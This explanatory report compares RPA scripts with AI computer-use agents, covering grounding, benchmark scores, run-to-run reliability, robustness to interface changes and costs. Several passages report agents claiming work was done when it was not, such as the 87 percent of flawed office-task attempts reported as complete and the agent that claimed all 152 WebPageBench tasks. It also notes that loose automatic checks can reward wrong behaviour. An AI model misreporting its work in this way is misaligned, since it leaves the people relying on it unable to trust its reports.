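At each turn, the program that runs the agent sends the model the goal, a record of its actions so far and a screenshot. Some agents send the element tree as well as the screenshot, or instead of it. The model writes its reasoning and then one action, such as clicking a point, typing text or scrolling. The program carries out the action, waits for the screen to settle and takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is done, outputs a request for human help or reaches its turn limit.

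*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and its collaborators of agents on long desktop tasks, uses this loop. The agents see only screenshots, the program pauses for three seconds after each action, and a task can take up to 500 turns.

Some agents can send several actions in one turn. Doing so cut the average number of turns for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 190 to 103 per task without lowering its score. But the model sees no screenshot between the actions in a batch. If a pop-up appears after the first click, the remaining clicks may land on it, as they would in a script.

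### Invoice 8841 without a script

Suppose the invoice firm's agent starts on the stationery supplier's bill for £412.50. The first screenshot shows the mailbox, and the model finds the unread email and outputs where to click. The next shows the attachment, and the model reads the supplier, invoice number, date and amount from it. The agent doesn't need the template that clerks filled in for the older bots, because the model can find the amount wherever the supplier printed it.

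The agent opens Ledger's invoice form, finds no match for the new supplier, and leaves the invoice for a clerk, as instructed. Once the clerk has added the supplier, the agent types the four values, compares them with the invoice in the next screenshot, and then has to find Save.

If Ledger's vendor swaps the Save and Cancel buttons overnight, the change does no harm, because the agent has no stored button positions. The model finds the word Save in the current screenshot and gives its position.

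The other changes that stopped scripts are also easier for an agent. If the Save button is renamed Post, the agent can usually tell from the rest of the form that it does the same job. A new ID doesn't appear on the screen, so it doesn't affect an agent that works from screenshots. The agent can close a pop-up that asks for a rating, and if the form is slow to load, it can wait and take another screenshot.

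An agent can still press the wrong button if its instructions are ambiguous, as can a script with a semantic selector. It can also misread the amount as £472.50, which a script that copies text from an element tree cannot do. Ledger accepts either amount, so the agent reports success despite the error.

### Finding the right spot

Early agents were weak at grounding, which means turning an instruction such as "press Save" into a point on the screen. Wornow and colleagues tested this on 422 web pages in 2024. They described one element on each page in words, asked a model to draw a box around it, and counted the answer as correct if the centre of the box fell inside the element.

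OpenAI's GPT-4 was right only 5 to 7 percent of the time without labels, and about 60 percent of the time when the researchers numbered every element so that it had only to choose a number. Labels from the page's code and labels from a trained detector that saw only the picture gave similar results, so the model's difficulty was mostly in choosing between elements. CogAgent, a smaller model trained specifically on screens, reached about 70 percent without labels. All the models did worse on small elements.

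Agents often work from a shrunken copy of the screen, which can make their clicks less accurate. If the program running the agent reduces a display from 1,920 pixels wide to 1,280, a Save button 1,600 pixels from the left edge appears at about 1,067. The program multiplies the model's coordinates by 1.5 before it moves the mouse, so an error of 10 pixels in the small picture becomes 15 on the real screen, enough to miss a small check box. Some agents can therefore zoom in on part of the screen before they click.

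Grounding has since improved a great deal. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a score of 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on small targets in professional software. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9 percent.

### Remembering earlier screens

A model's context window is the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. Screenshots fill it quickly, so agents commonly keep the latest few and replace the rest with a written summary. The model then works without any details the summary leaves out.

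*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a test by UiPath, includes tasks built around this weakness. In some, the agent has to page through a list of invoices and remember which ones it has processed. In others, it has to keep a running total across several pages.

OpenAI acknowledges that each round of summarising can drop details, such as why an earlier fix failed, and developers have tried to reduce this loss. In Codex, OpenAI's product for programmers, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

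An accounts department can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent one invoice at a time. If a work queue tracks finished invoices, the agent has to remember only four values rather than its progress through all 270.

### Learning to use software

A general language model has learned from its training text what an invoice is and what a Save button does. To operate a program, it also has to learn which action to take on which screen, and developers teach it this in two main ways.

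The first training method uses demonstrations. People carry out tasks while a program records each screen and click, as they did for the Mind2Web dataset, and the model learns to predict the person's next action from the screen. This works well for ordinary steps, but people who record demonstrations make few mistakes, so the training data contains few examples of recovering from one.

The second is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Developers set up a simulated copy of a program, let the model attempt a task many times and check each result automatically. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. An attempt counts as a success even if the agent opened the wrong form and closed it before finishing the job, so the model can learn to recover. Developers use a simulation because the model will make thousands of mistakes during training. A copy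 of Ledger can be reset after each attempt, and a duplicate payment in it sends no money to a real supplier.

A model can learn the wrong behavior if the automatic check is too loose. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example from test design, in which a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the places along the way, so a driving route also passes. A model trained with that check would learn that driving routes are acceptable.

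### From ACT-1 to GPT-6

In September 2022 Adept, an American start-up, demonstrated ACT-1, a model that worked through a browser extension. A user typed a request, and the model clicked, typed and scrolled through ordinary web applications to carry it out. Adept showed videos but gave no success rates.

ProAgent, a research system from November 2023, was designed as an alternative to RPA. A language model wrote the workflow from a person's instructions, and the workflow could call a model at steps that needed judgement. In one example, the workflow read a spreadsheet of a company's business lines, decided whether each served consumers or other businesses, and sent a different message in each case. ProAgent reached other programs through ready-made connections, so it did not have to find anything on a screen.

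ECLAIR, a 2024 system from Wornow and colleagues, operated software through the screen. Its model could draft a procedure from a recording of somebody doing the task. When the model had screenshots and a log of the clicks, 93 percent of its drafts were good enough for a person to follow, compared with 60 percent when it had only a description of the task.

The researchers then tested the agent on 30 tasks in web applications for software development and online shops. It completed 40 percent of them with a written procedure and 17 percent without one. That difference is a fairer measure of what the procedures added than the paper's comparison with an earlier GPT-4 agent, which scored 0 percent because the researchers had chosen only tasks that agent had failed.

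Anthropic offered computer use to outside developers in October 2024, with its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company said it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill had carried over to other programs. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own browser on the company's servers and handed control back to the user for logins and payments.

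By 2026 the companies had built computer use into their general products, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, and open-source agents such as OpenClaw were also available. Computer use was the main selling point of GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI presented the model as a way to work across applications without building an API integration for each one. Blue Prism's customers had bought bots for the same reason. OpenAI also showed reporters a video of somebody directing a computer by voice, which Fortune (2026) describes as seemingly seamless, "albeit staged". GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

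### The OSWorld record

The longest record of progress comes from OSWorld, a set of 369 short tasks in real desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. After the agent finishes, a script checks the state of the machine. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks.

Most of the later scores come from the companies that made the agents. GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) and DevStyler repeat some of these scores, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official table of checked results.

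| Date | Agent or model | Tasks completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agents at publication | About 12% | Cristescu and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | GReverse |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% | OpenAI, at launch |
| Autumn 2025 | Agent S3 | 62.6% | Cristescu and colleagues |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | DevStyler |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | GReverse |
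| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | DevStyler |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | Yutori |

Agents matched human scores on OSWorld in early 2026, less than two years after the test appeared. The scores are not strictly comparable, however. In July 2025 a rebuilt version, OSWorld-Verified, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news. Agent S3, which wraps extra software around a model, raised its score to 69.9 percent when it could make ten attempts and keep the best. The set-up also affects the score of a single model. R&D World warns that Anthropic's OSWorld figures reflect a bug fix in the zoom tool and a higher limit on how much the model can write.

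Checking whether an agent has succeeded is also hard. In WebArena, the set of web tasks from which Wornow and colleagues drew their 30, a language model judges some answers. Cristescu and colleagues report that it accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as on the final result. Claude Opus 5 got 75.7 percent on this measure, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld itself. Its weaknesses, like those of other models, included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal.

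OSWorld's greatest limitation is that its tasks are short. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and few tasks involve more than two programs. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) adds that the older tests mostly used static screens with clean text, so agents' scores were higher than users could expect on real software.

### Why long tasks fail more often

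If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 50 steps without a mistake 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it does so 95 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the average task in OSWorld, which takes about 30 steps, and in OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 took 318.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
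|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97% |

An agent that looks reliable on short tasks can be nearly useless on long ones, and a small improvement in reliability at each step makes it much more likely to finish a long task.

Wornow and colleagues' results fit this pattern well. GPT-4 chose the right next action 92 percent of the time with a written procedure and 83 percent without one. The tasks averaged 8.7 steps, so the formula predicts completion rates of 48 and 20 percent. The actual rates were 40 and 17 percent. The researchers attribute failed tasks to poor grounding, which would explain the shortfall, since the formula covers only the choice of action.

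The formula also assumes that any mistake ruins the task. This is often true of a script, which continues its sequence after an error. An agent sees a new screenshot after each action and can correct itself. Suppose it gets 99 percent of steps right and notices and undoes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so it completes 50-step tasks about 95 percent of the time, as it would if it made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none. The corrections add few steps, because a 50-step run contains only half a mistake on average.

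This works only if the agent can undo the mistake. An agent that presses Cancel by accident can reopen the form and type the invoice again, but it can't take back a payment sent to the wrong supplier. A firm can help by requiring approval before irreversible actions.

An agent must also notice its mistakes, which GPT-4 did only some of the time. Wornow and colleagues showed it complete runs and runs they had cut short. When GPT-4 judged a run complete, it was right 90 percent of the time. It was much worse at telling whether an action was possible on the current screen, such as whether a button was visible and active. It recognised only 36 percent of the cases in which the action was possible.

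### Tasks that take people an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0 tests longer work, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim, similar to the invoice firm's work. The agent has to follow a guide, find the employee's details in an earlier report, fill in an old reimbursement portal, and match receipts in an email account with charges on a bank statement. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

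Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint an agent meets, while the strict score counts only fully correct tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, scoring 54.8 percent on the partial score and 20.6 percent on the strict one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 and 13.0 percent.

As expected, agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

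*OSWorld 2.0* found that the agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check. These failures had become a bigger problem than clicking. Every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, which left most of the benefit of error recovery unused.

The test measures more than the ability to use a screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, API calls and file operations, although the tasks were meant to centre on graphical programs. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort more evenly. Bypassing the screen where possible may be sensible, but the resulting score is weaker evidence of how well an agent would work on a remote desktop where it has only pixels.

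Scores rose quickly over the following months. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a partial score of 72.6 percent on the tasks that work without internet access, according to OpenAI. In a simulation of its speed, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores for a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, again on the offline tasks.

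| Model | Partial score on OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Part of the rise comes from the new version of the test, since GPT-6 Astra scores seven points higher on it than on OSWorld 2.0. Changed conditions also inflated the 77.9 percent that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev, which keeps a table of scores, notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The gain of nearly six points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on the same version is more reliable evidence of progress.

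Anthropic's comparison includes GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about 64.5 percent. But only about a third of the exam's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

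A partial score includes credit for unfinished tasks, so an agent that scores 89.3 percent may complete far fewer than nine tasks in ten. An agent from Simular, a company that helped create OSWorld 2.0, scored 73.0 percent on the benchmark's partial measure but only 28.25 percent on its strict one. At the invoice firm, an entry with the right supplier, number and date but the wrong amount would earn three quarters of the credit, and the accounts department would still have to find and correct the error.

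### Business software

Two tests from 2025 covered the kinds of program that RPA bots usually operate. UI-CUBE has 226 tasks, of which 136 are simple and involve a single part of a screen, such as a calendar or a drop-down list. These parts appear in most forms but vary a lot, so the test includes 15 to 20 versions of most kinds. The other 90 tasks are longer and include copying data from spreadsheets into forms and using imitations of SAP, Salesforce and other business systems.

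Five leading models completed 67 to 85 percent of the simple tasks, compared with 97.9 percent for people. On the complex tasks, the models completed 9 to 19 percent and people 61.2 percent. The people had never used the applications before, so experienced clerks would probably have done better. UiPath sells both scripts and agents and entered its own agent in the test, so its interest in the results is mixed. The low scores did not make agents, its newer product, look good.

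*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a test copy of Salesforce, a program for managing customers, on 300 tasks drawn from interviews with its users. The best completed 39 percent of the tasks, or 50 percent when given demonstrations, which also cut the time by 13 percent. Agents built on open-source models completed less than 5 percent, even though some of those models did well on OSWorld, so skill in one set of programs evidently did not carry over well to another.

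Cristescu and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in memory and planning that better training would not remove. Later results make this doubtful, because scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, have risen sharply even though the newest models use the same basic loop. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 17.4 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent. OpenAI lists the test under professional work rather than computer use, so it measures more than skill at operating a screen.

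The strongest results on office work come from *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, with no element tree and no direct access to the files. A program then checked each saved file item by item.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 percent. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and all three scored above 99 percent on the other 50. These scores are average shares of items correct, so they again give credit for partly completed tasks, but few errors remain at this level. The test covers well-known programs and short instructions, so it doesn't show how the same agents would do in an unfamiliar accounting system.

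Reading errors caused between 48 and 100 percent of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Several agents, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. An agent might copy a figure wrongly from the screen, then enter it in the right cell and save the file properly.

The agents rarely reported these errors. Across all the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87 percent) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

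Repeating the work helps less than it would if an agent's mistakes were independent. Artificial Analysis compared repeated attempts by four models, and 29 to 54 percent of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time. If the invoice firm ran its agent twice on each bill and compared the entries, it would catch an amount that the agent misread once, but not one that it misread the same way both times. Checking the entries against the supplier's statement or the purchase order would catch both.

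## Scripts and agents tested on the same work

Most benchmarks test only agents, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent would do a firm's work better than the bot the firm already has. Two studies compared a script and an agent on the same jobs, and in both the script was faster and made fewer mistakes. However, both studies used models well behind those of December 2026, and only one exercise in either study involved a screen that changed.

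### Exercises from a practice website

In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) used three exercises from the RPA Challenge, a website of practice tasks for bot developers. They automated each exercise in UiPath and also gave it to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

In the price exercise, the software picks a company from a drop-down list, monitors its fictional share price and alerts the user when the price falls below $70. In the invoice exercise, it copies an ID and a due date from each row of a table, opens a picture of the invoice, reads four more values and writes everything to a file. In the form exercise, it copies employees' details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move after every round.

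| Exercise | Time per run, script | Time per run, agent | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent | Building time, script | Building time, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 53.9 s | 109.8 s | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 20 s | 202.8 s | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 240 min | 15 min |
| Moving form | 139.8 s | – | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 40 min | – |

The agent clicked in the right places and read the invoices well. It failed mostly because of odd decisions, such as opening the office suite LibreOffice for no reason, and it usually didn't recover from them. The model received only the three latest screenshots at each step, and it had trouble keeping track of the whole job. Because of this, the researchers had already limited the exercise to the four invoices on the first page.

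On the moving form, the agent kept finding the right fields, but the program froze after several actions. Refreshing it made the agent lose its place, so the researchers stopped after one run. The UiPath script completed all ten of its runs, so a script that finds fields by their labels can work even when the fields move.

The agent took less time to build, but the researchers timed each build only once, with one developer. The developer spent about half of the script's 240 minutes learning to use optical character recognition and fixing a formatting mistake. Video tutorials for the same exercise took roughly an hour in total, which is still four times as long as the agent needed. The researchers also stopped timing at the first successful run. An agent that succeeds six times in ten needs more work before a firm can use it, and they did not time that work.

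One agent run on the invoices cost about $0.28, or seven cents per invoice. Průcha and colleagues suggest that this could make agents attractive for small, infrequent jobs, since a firm would save on developers' time. They give no running cost for the UiPath script.

*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) found a similar difference in effort when collecting data from websites. On simple pages, scripts written with a language model's help took two to four attempts to get working, while agents took at most one. On sites with logins and puzzles designed to block bots, the scripts failed completely. Agents could do the work, but Claude needed at least five attempts and a lot of debugging.

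### Mammogram reports from a laboratory

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated a task for a Brazilian breast specialist who had been downloading patients' reports by hand from a laboratory's web portal. The software had to log in, find each patient, and download mammogram and ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025, leaving out duplicates and similarly named letters about surgery.

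One version was a Playwright script. In the other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model, controlled the browser through the open-source library browser-use. Each version processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The table adds the two rounds together.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Unwanted documents downloaded | 5 of 314 | 11 of 314 |
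| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Accuracy counts every document that the software correctly ignored, which makes both versions look good. A program that downloaded nothing would score 69 percent. For a doctor, a missing report is probably worse than an extra letter, and only the agent missed reports.

All five missed reports were in the first round, when the agent found 66 of 71 (92.96 percent). A week later it found all 71. The published percentages also imply that it downloaded seven unwanted documents in the first round and four in the second. That makes 12 mistakes in the first round and four in the second, while the script made two in one round and three in the other. The agent was almost as accurate as the script by the second round, but a clinic could not have known beforehand how many mistakes it would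 make in a given week.

Schulz and colleagues also report that both versions downloaded every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory. This can't be right for the agent, which missed five reports. If those belonged to five different patients, the agent downloaded every expected report for only 60 of the 65 patients in the first round, or 92 percent. The study's conclusion that the two versions carried out the steps equally reliably depends partly on the reported figure of 65 out of 65.

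The script's mistakes were easier to explain. Some reports appeared in a frame (a page embedded in another page), and the script sometimes chose the largest frame instead of the one with the report, or read a frame before it had loaded. After the researchers corrected this, the fault did not return in later tests. They could not explain why the agent's results varied. They suggest the model misjudged the content of some documents, but the agent used fixed code for that check, with the same rules as the script.

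The agent was therefore partly scripted. Fixed code filtered documents, saved the files and checked for duplicates, while the model worked out how to move through the portal. Even so, the agent took 13 times as long and cost six times as much per report as the scripted version. The cost figures cover cloud computing and model calls, but not building or repairing either version.

The portal's layout didn't change during the study, so the study didn't test whether the agent could adapt, as the researchers acknowledge. Newer models are also much better. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, and it scored 90.8 percent at about 90 seconds per task. In the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 4 needed 203 seconds for four invoices. The tasks differ, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but an agent would probably do better on the same exercises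 now than the 2025 results show.

### What ten clean runs prove

A script that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about 6 percent of the time, so ten successes in ten runs don't prove that a script is reliable.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a result rules out any failure rate that would make it less than 5 percent likely. For ten runs, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

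| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The agent's results are just as uncertain. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 26 and 88 percent. Průcha and colleagues tested whether the gap between six and ten successes could be due to chance. They found that two equally reliable systems would differ by that much in almost 9 percent of such experiments, and concluded that they could not say which was more reliable. The frozen run on the moving form is even weaker evidence, since an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of failing its first run.

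The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble future work. Ten runs of a script on the same unchanged web page are almost one run repeated. They are good evidence that the script will work on that page tomorrow, but little evidence that it will handle a new supplier's invoice or an updated form. The Playwright script's 142 downloads were also repeats, the same 71 reports fetched twice. Based on those 71 alone, the script could still miss up to 4 percent of new reports.

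A firm with enough work can gather better evidence quickly. The invoice firm enters 270 invoices a day, so it would have 299 test cases in just over a day. Somebody would have to compare each entry with the original to catch silent errors, which would take about ten hours at two minutes each. If all 299 are correct, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of entries are wrong, for that mix of invoices and that version of Ledger.

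Comparing two good systems takes far more runs. Suppose a script gets 1 percent of invoices wrong and an agent 2 percent. By the standard sample-size formula, a test needs about 2,300 invoices per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is eight or nine days of the firm's invoices, and none of the direct comparisons used nearly that many.

### The same task, run again

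An agent can fail today at a task it completed yesterday, even if the screen and the instructions are identical. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent all ten times. It therefore completed about 42 percent of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. These tasks are the riskiest for a buyer, because one successful demonstration can make them look automated.

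Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier. It completed 70.2 percent of tasks on an average run and 61.2 percent three times in a row. If every task had the same 70.2 percent chance of success, it would have completed only about 35 percent three times in a row (0.702³). So the model could do most tasks nearly every time and failed at others nearly every time. A firm can identify the tasks it usually fails during a trial and keep them away from the agent.

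Newer models may be even more consistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks, its overall score varied by about 1.8 points, though results on individual tasks may have varied more.

Průcha and colleagues regretted that they could not easily lower the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words and actions is. Lowering it might not have helped. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models, two became more consistent, but the third, a version of Qwen, completed only 16.6 percent of tasks three times in a row, down from 22.2 percent. Even without that randomness, small differences in the screen or its timing can lead an agent to act differently.

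Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success raised GPT-5's rate of three successes in a row from 45.4 to 57.6 percent, and Claude's from 61.2 to 67.3 percent. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from ambiguous instructions. "Enter the invoice date", for example, could mean the date printed on the bill or the date it arrived.

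An average score can hide this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran several models twice on the same 278 small interface tasks, and no model's overall pass rate moved by more than 1.4 percent. But when GPT-5.4 mini had browser tools, about 25 of its tasks (9 percent) passed in one run and failed in the other, with almost as many changing in one direction as in the other.

Agents' scores can vary much more between runs on longer business tasks. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An accounts department can't plan its staffing around results that vary this much.

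### Recorded steps after an update

The main selling point of agents over scripts is that they cope when the screen changes. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) is the closest test of this, and it used phone apps. Some phone agents save money by recording the steps of a successful run and replaying them later. Each recorded step stores an element's type, label, position and surroundings, and needs only a close match, much like a fuzzy selector.

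The researchers recorded steps in nine Android apps, then replayed them on a later release of each app where something along the recorded path had changed. They ran each of the 45 tasks 15 times with each method.

| Method, on the updated app | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Steps recorded on the old version | 37.6% |
| Small model on the device, no recorded steps | 47.7% |
| Steps recorded on the new version | about 93% |
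| Old steps, checked and repaired by a larger model | 93.8% |
| Larger model in control throughout | 97.5% |

The recorded steps weren't pure RPA scripts, because the device also ran a small model, but the results still show what scripts and agents each do well. The recorded steps worked well until the app changed, then did worse than having no recording. The larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed nearly everything without a recording. The researchers chose releases that altered a recorded path, so the test measures the damage from such updates but not their frequency.

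In 62.2 percent of runs, a step that the update had broken still pressed something, and the agent did not notice the error until three steps later. On Ledger's invoice form, an agent can type a date into the wrong box and press Save within three steps.

The method in the fourth row checks each recorded step before and after carrying it out. If a check fails, the method sends the larger model a description of what changed in the element tree around that step. The larger model repaired 79.1 percent of failing steps from this description alone. The method called the larger model once in every five runs, compared with 12.6 calls per run when the larger model did everything.

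An agent's written notes can also contain outdated assumptions. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested this with 180 tasks in GitLab, a web application for managing software projects. Agents built up notes on version 15 and then used them on versions 16 and 18. One agent completed 88 tasks on version 18 when it started fresh and 62 with its old notes. Another fell from 90 to 70. The notes still contained details such as button identifiers and positions from the old pages.

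The researchers' own system performed about the same with old material, completing 111 tasks compared with 110 fresh. It stores each step both as code and in plain language, and checks that the screen is as expected before and after the code runs. If a check fails, a model follows the plain-language version. In a separate test on 258 hard web tasks, combining code and plain language completed 38.4 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for code alone and 33.3 percent for plain language alone. All three rates are low, so the test is better evidence for combining the two than for readiness for business use.

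### Restyled screens, pop-ups and delays

Changes that affect only a screen's appearance can stop image matching from working at all. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) replayed three recorded workflows after switching the computer to dark mode. The share of elements the system found by stored image fell from 74.4 percent to zero. All nine runs still succeeded because the system had other ways to find each element. By the same arithmetic as before, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28 percent.

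Agents have no stored images to go out of date, but changes to an app's appearance can still make them fail. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on six simple apps built for the study, including a calendar and a messenger, and varied the apps' colours, fonts, language and text. Across more than 10,000 runs, agents' results usually varied more between versions of an app than between repeated runs on one version. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the UiPath comparison, sent a message successfully 75 percent of the time in one version and 20 percent in another, so a firm that tested it only on the first would have badly overestimated its reliability.

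Later models were less sensitive to cosmetic changes to the desktop. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, these changes cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate from 70.2 to 67.5 percent, and its rate of three successes in a row from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's rates fell slightly less, and the drop was within the range of chance.

Disturbances that interrupt the work do more harm. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance to web and phone tasks, including pop-ups, slow loading, misleading labels and changed colours. Most agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as completed if an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, a generous rule, but success rates still fell for all five web and desktop agents, by 13.8 to 42.9 percent of their original values. The best agent's success rate fell from 85.6 to 71.4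 percent.

| Type of disturbance | Fall in success rate, relative to the clean screen |
|---|---|
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Controls that respond in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Appearance and layout | 16.0% |

These averages include two phone agents, one of which had the largest fall, 78.6 percent. Agents coped best with a changed appearance, where image-based scripts are weakest, and worst with timing, which also causes trouble for scripts. People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks finished all of them within the agents' ten-step limit.

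The disturbances also made agents act less safely. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6 percent of runs on clean screens and 78.6 percent of runs on disturbed ones. On an accounts screen, an unsafe action might be accepting a pop-up prompt to overwrite an existing invoice.

*StressWeb* (2026) also found that a change in how a page responds hurts agents more than a change in how it looks, and that agents become worse at judging whether they have succeeded. If an agent mistakes a failed save for a successful one, the error goes unnoticed instead of visibly stopping the work.

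None of these tests ran an ordinary RPA script and a current agent on the same business form before and after the same change. Such a test could use the six imitation websites in *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), where a researcher can replace one control while keeping the task identical. For example, the control for choosing a hotel date can be a pop-up calendar, an always-open calendar or a text box. The sites record what the user did, so they could score either a script or an agent.

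The researchers have so far published only overall agent scores, not separate scores for the original and altered controls. One agent reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the sites' records confirmed only 59 percent of them.

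## What a script, an agent and a mix of the two cost

The tests so far measure speed and mistakes. A firm choosing between a script and an agent also has to count what each one costs to build, repair and run. One formula covers all of this:

cost per case = (building + repairs) ÷ number of cases + running cost + error rate × cost of an error

A case is one task, such as entering an invoice or downloading a report. Building and repair costs include the pay of the people who do the work, and running cost covers licences, computers and model calls. The last term is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of finding and fixing it.

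Suppose a script costs $2,000 to build, needs two $300 repairs and costs 3 cents an invoice to run. It makes errors on 1 percent of invoices, and each error costs $5. Over 10,000 invoices, building and repairs come to 26 cents an invoice, and the total is 34 cents. Over 500 invoices, the total is $5.28 an invoice. A clerk on $80,000 a year costs about $47 an hour, or 79 cents a minute, so typing an invoice by hand in five minutes costs $3.95. The script costs less than the clerk only above about 670 invoices.

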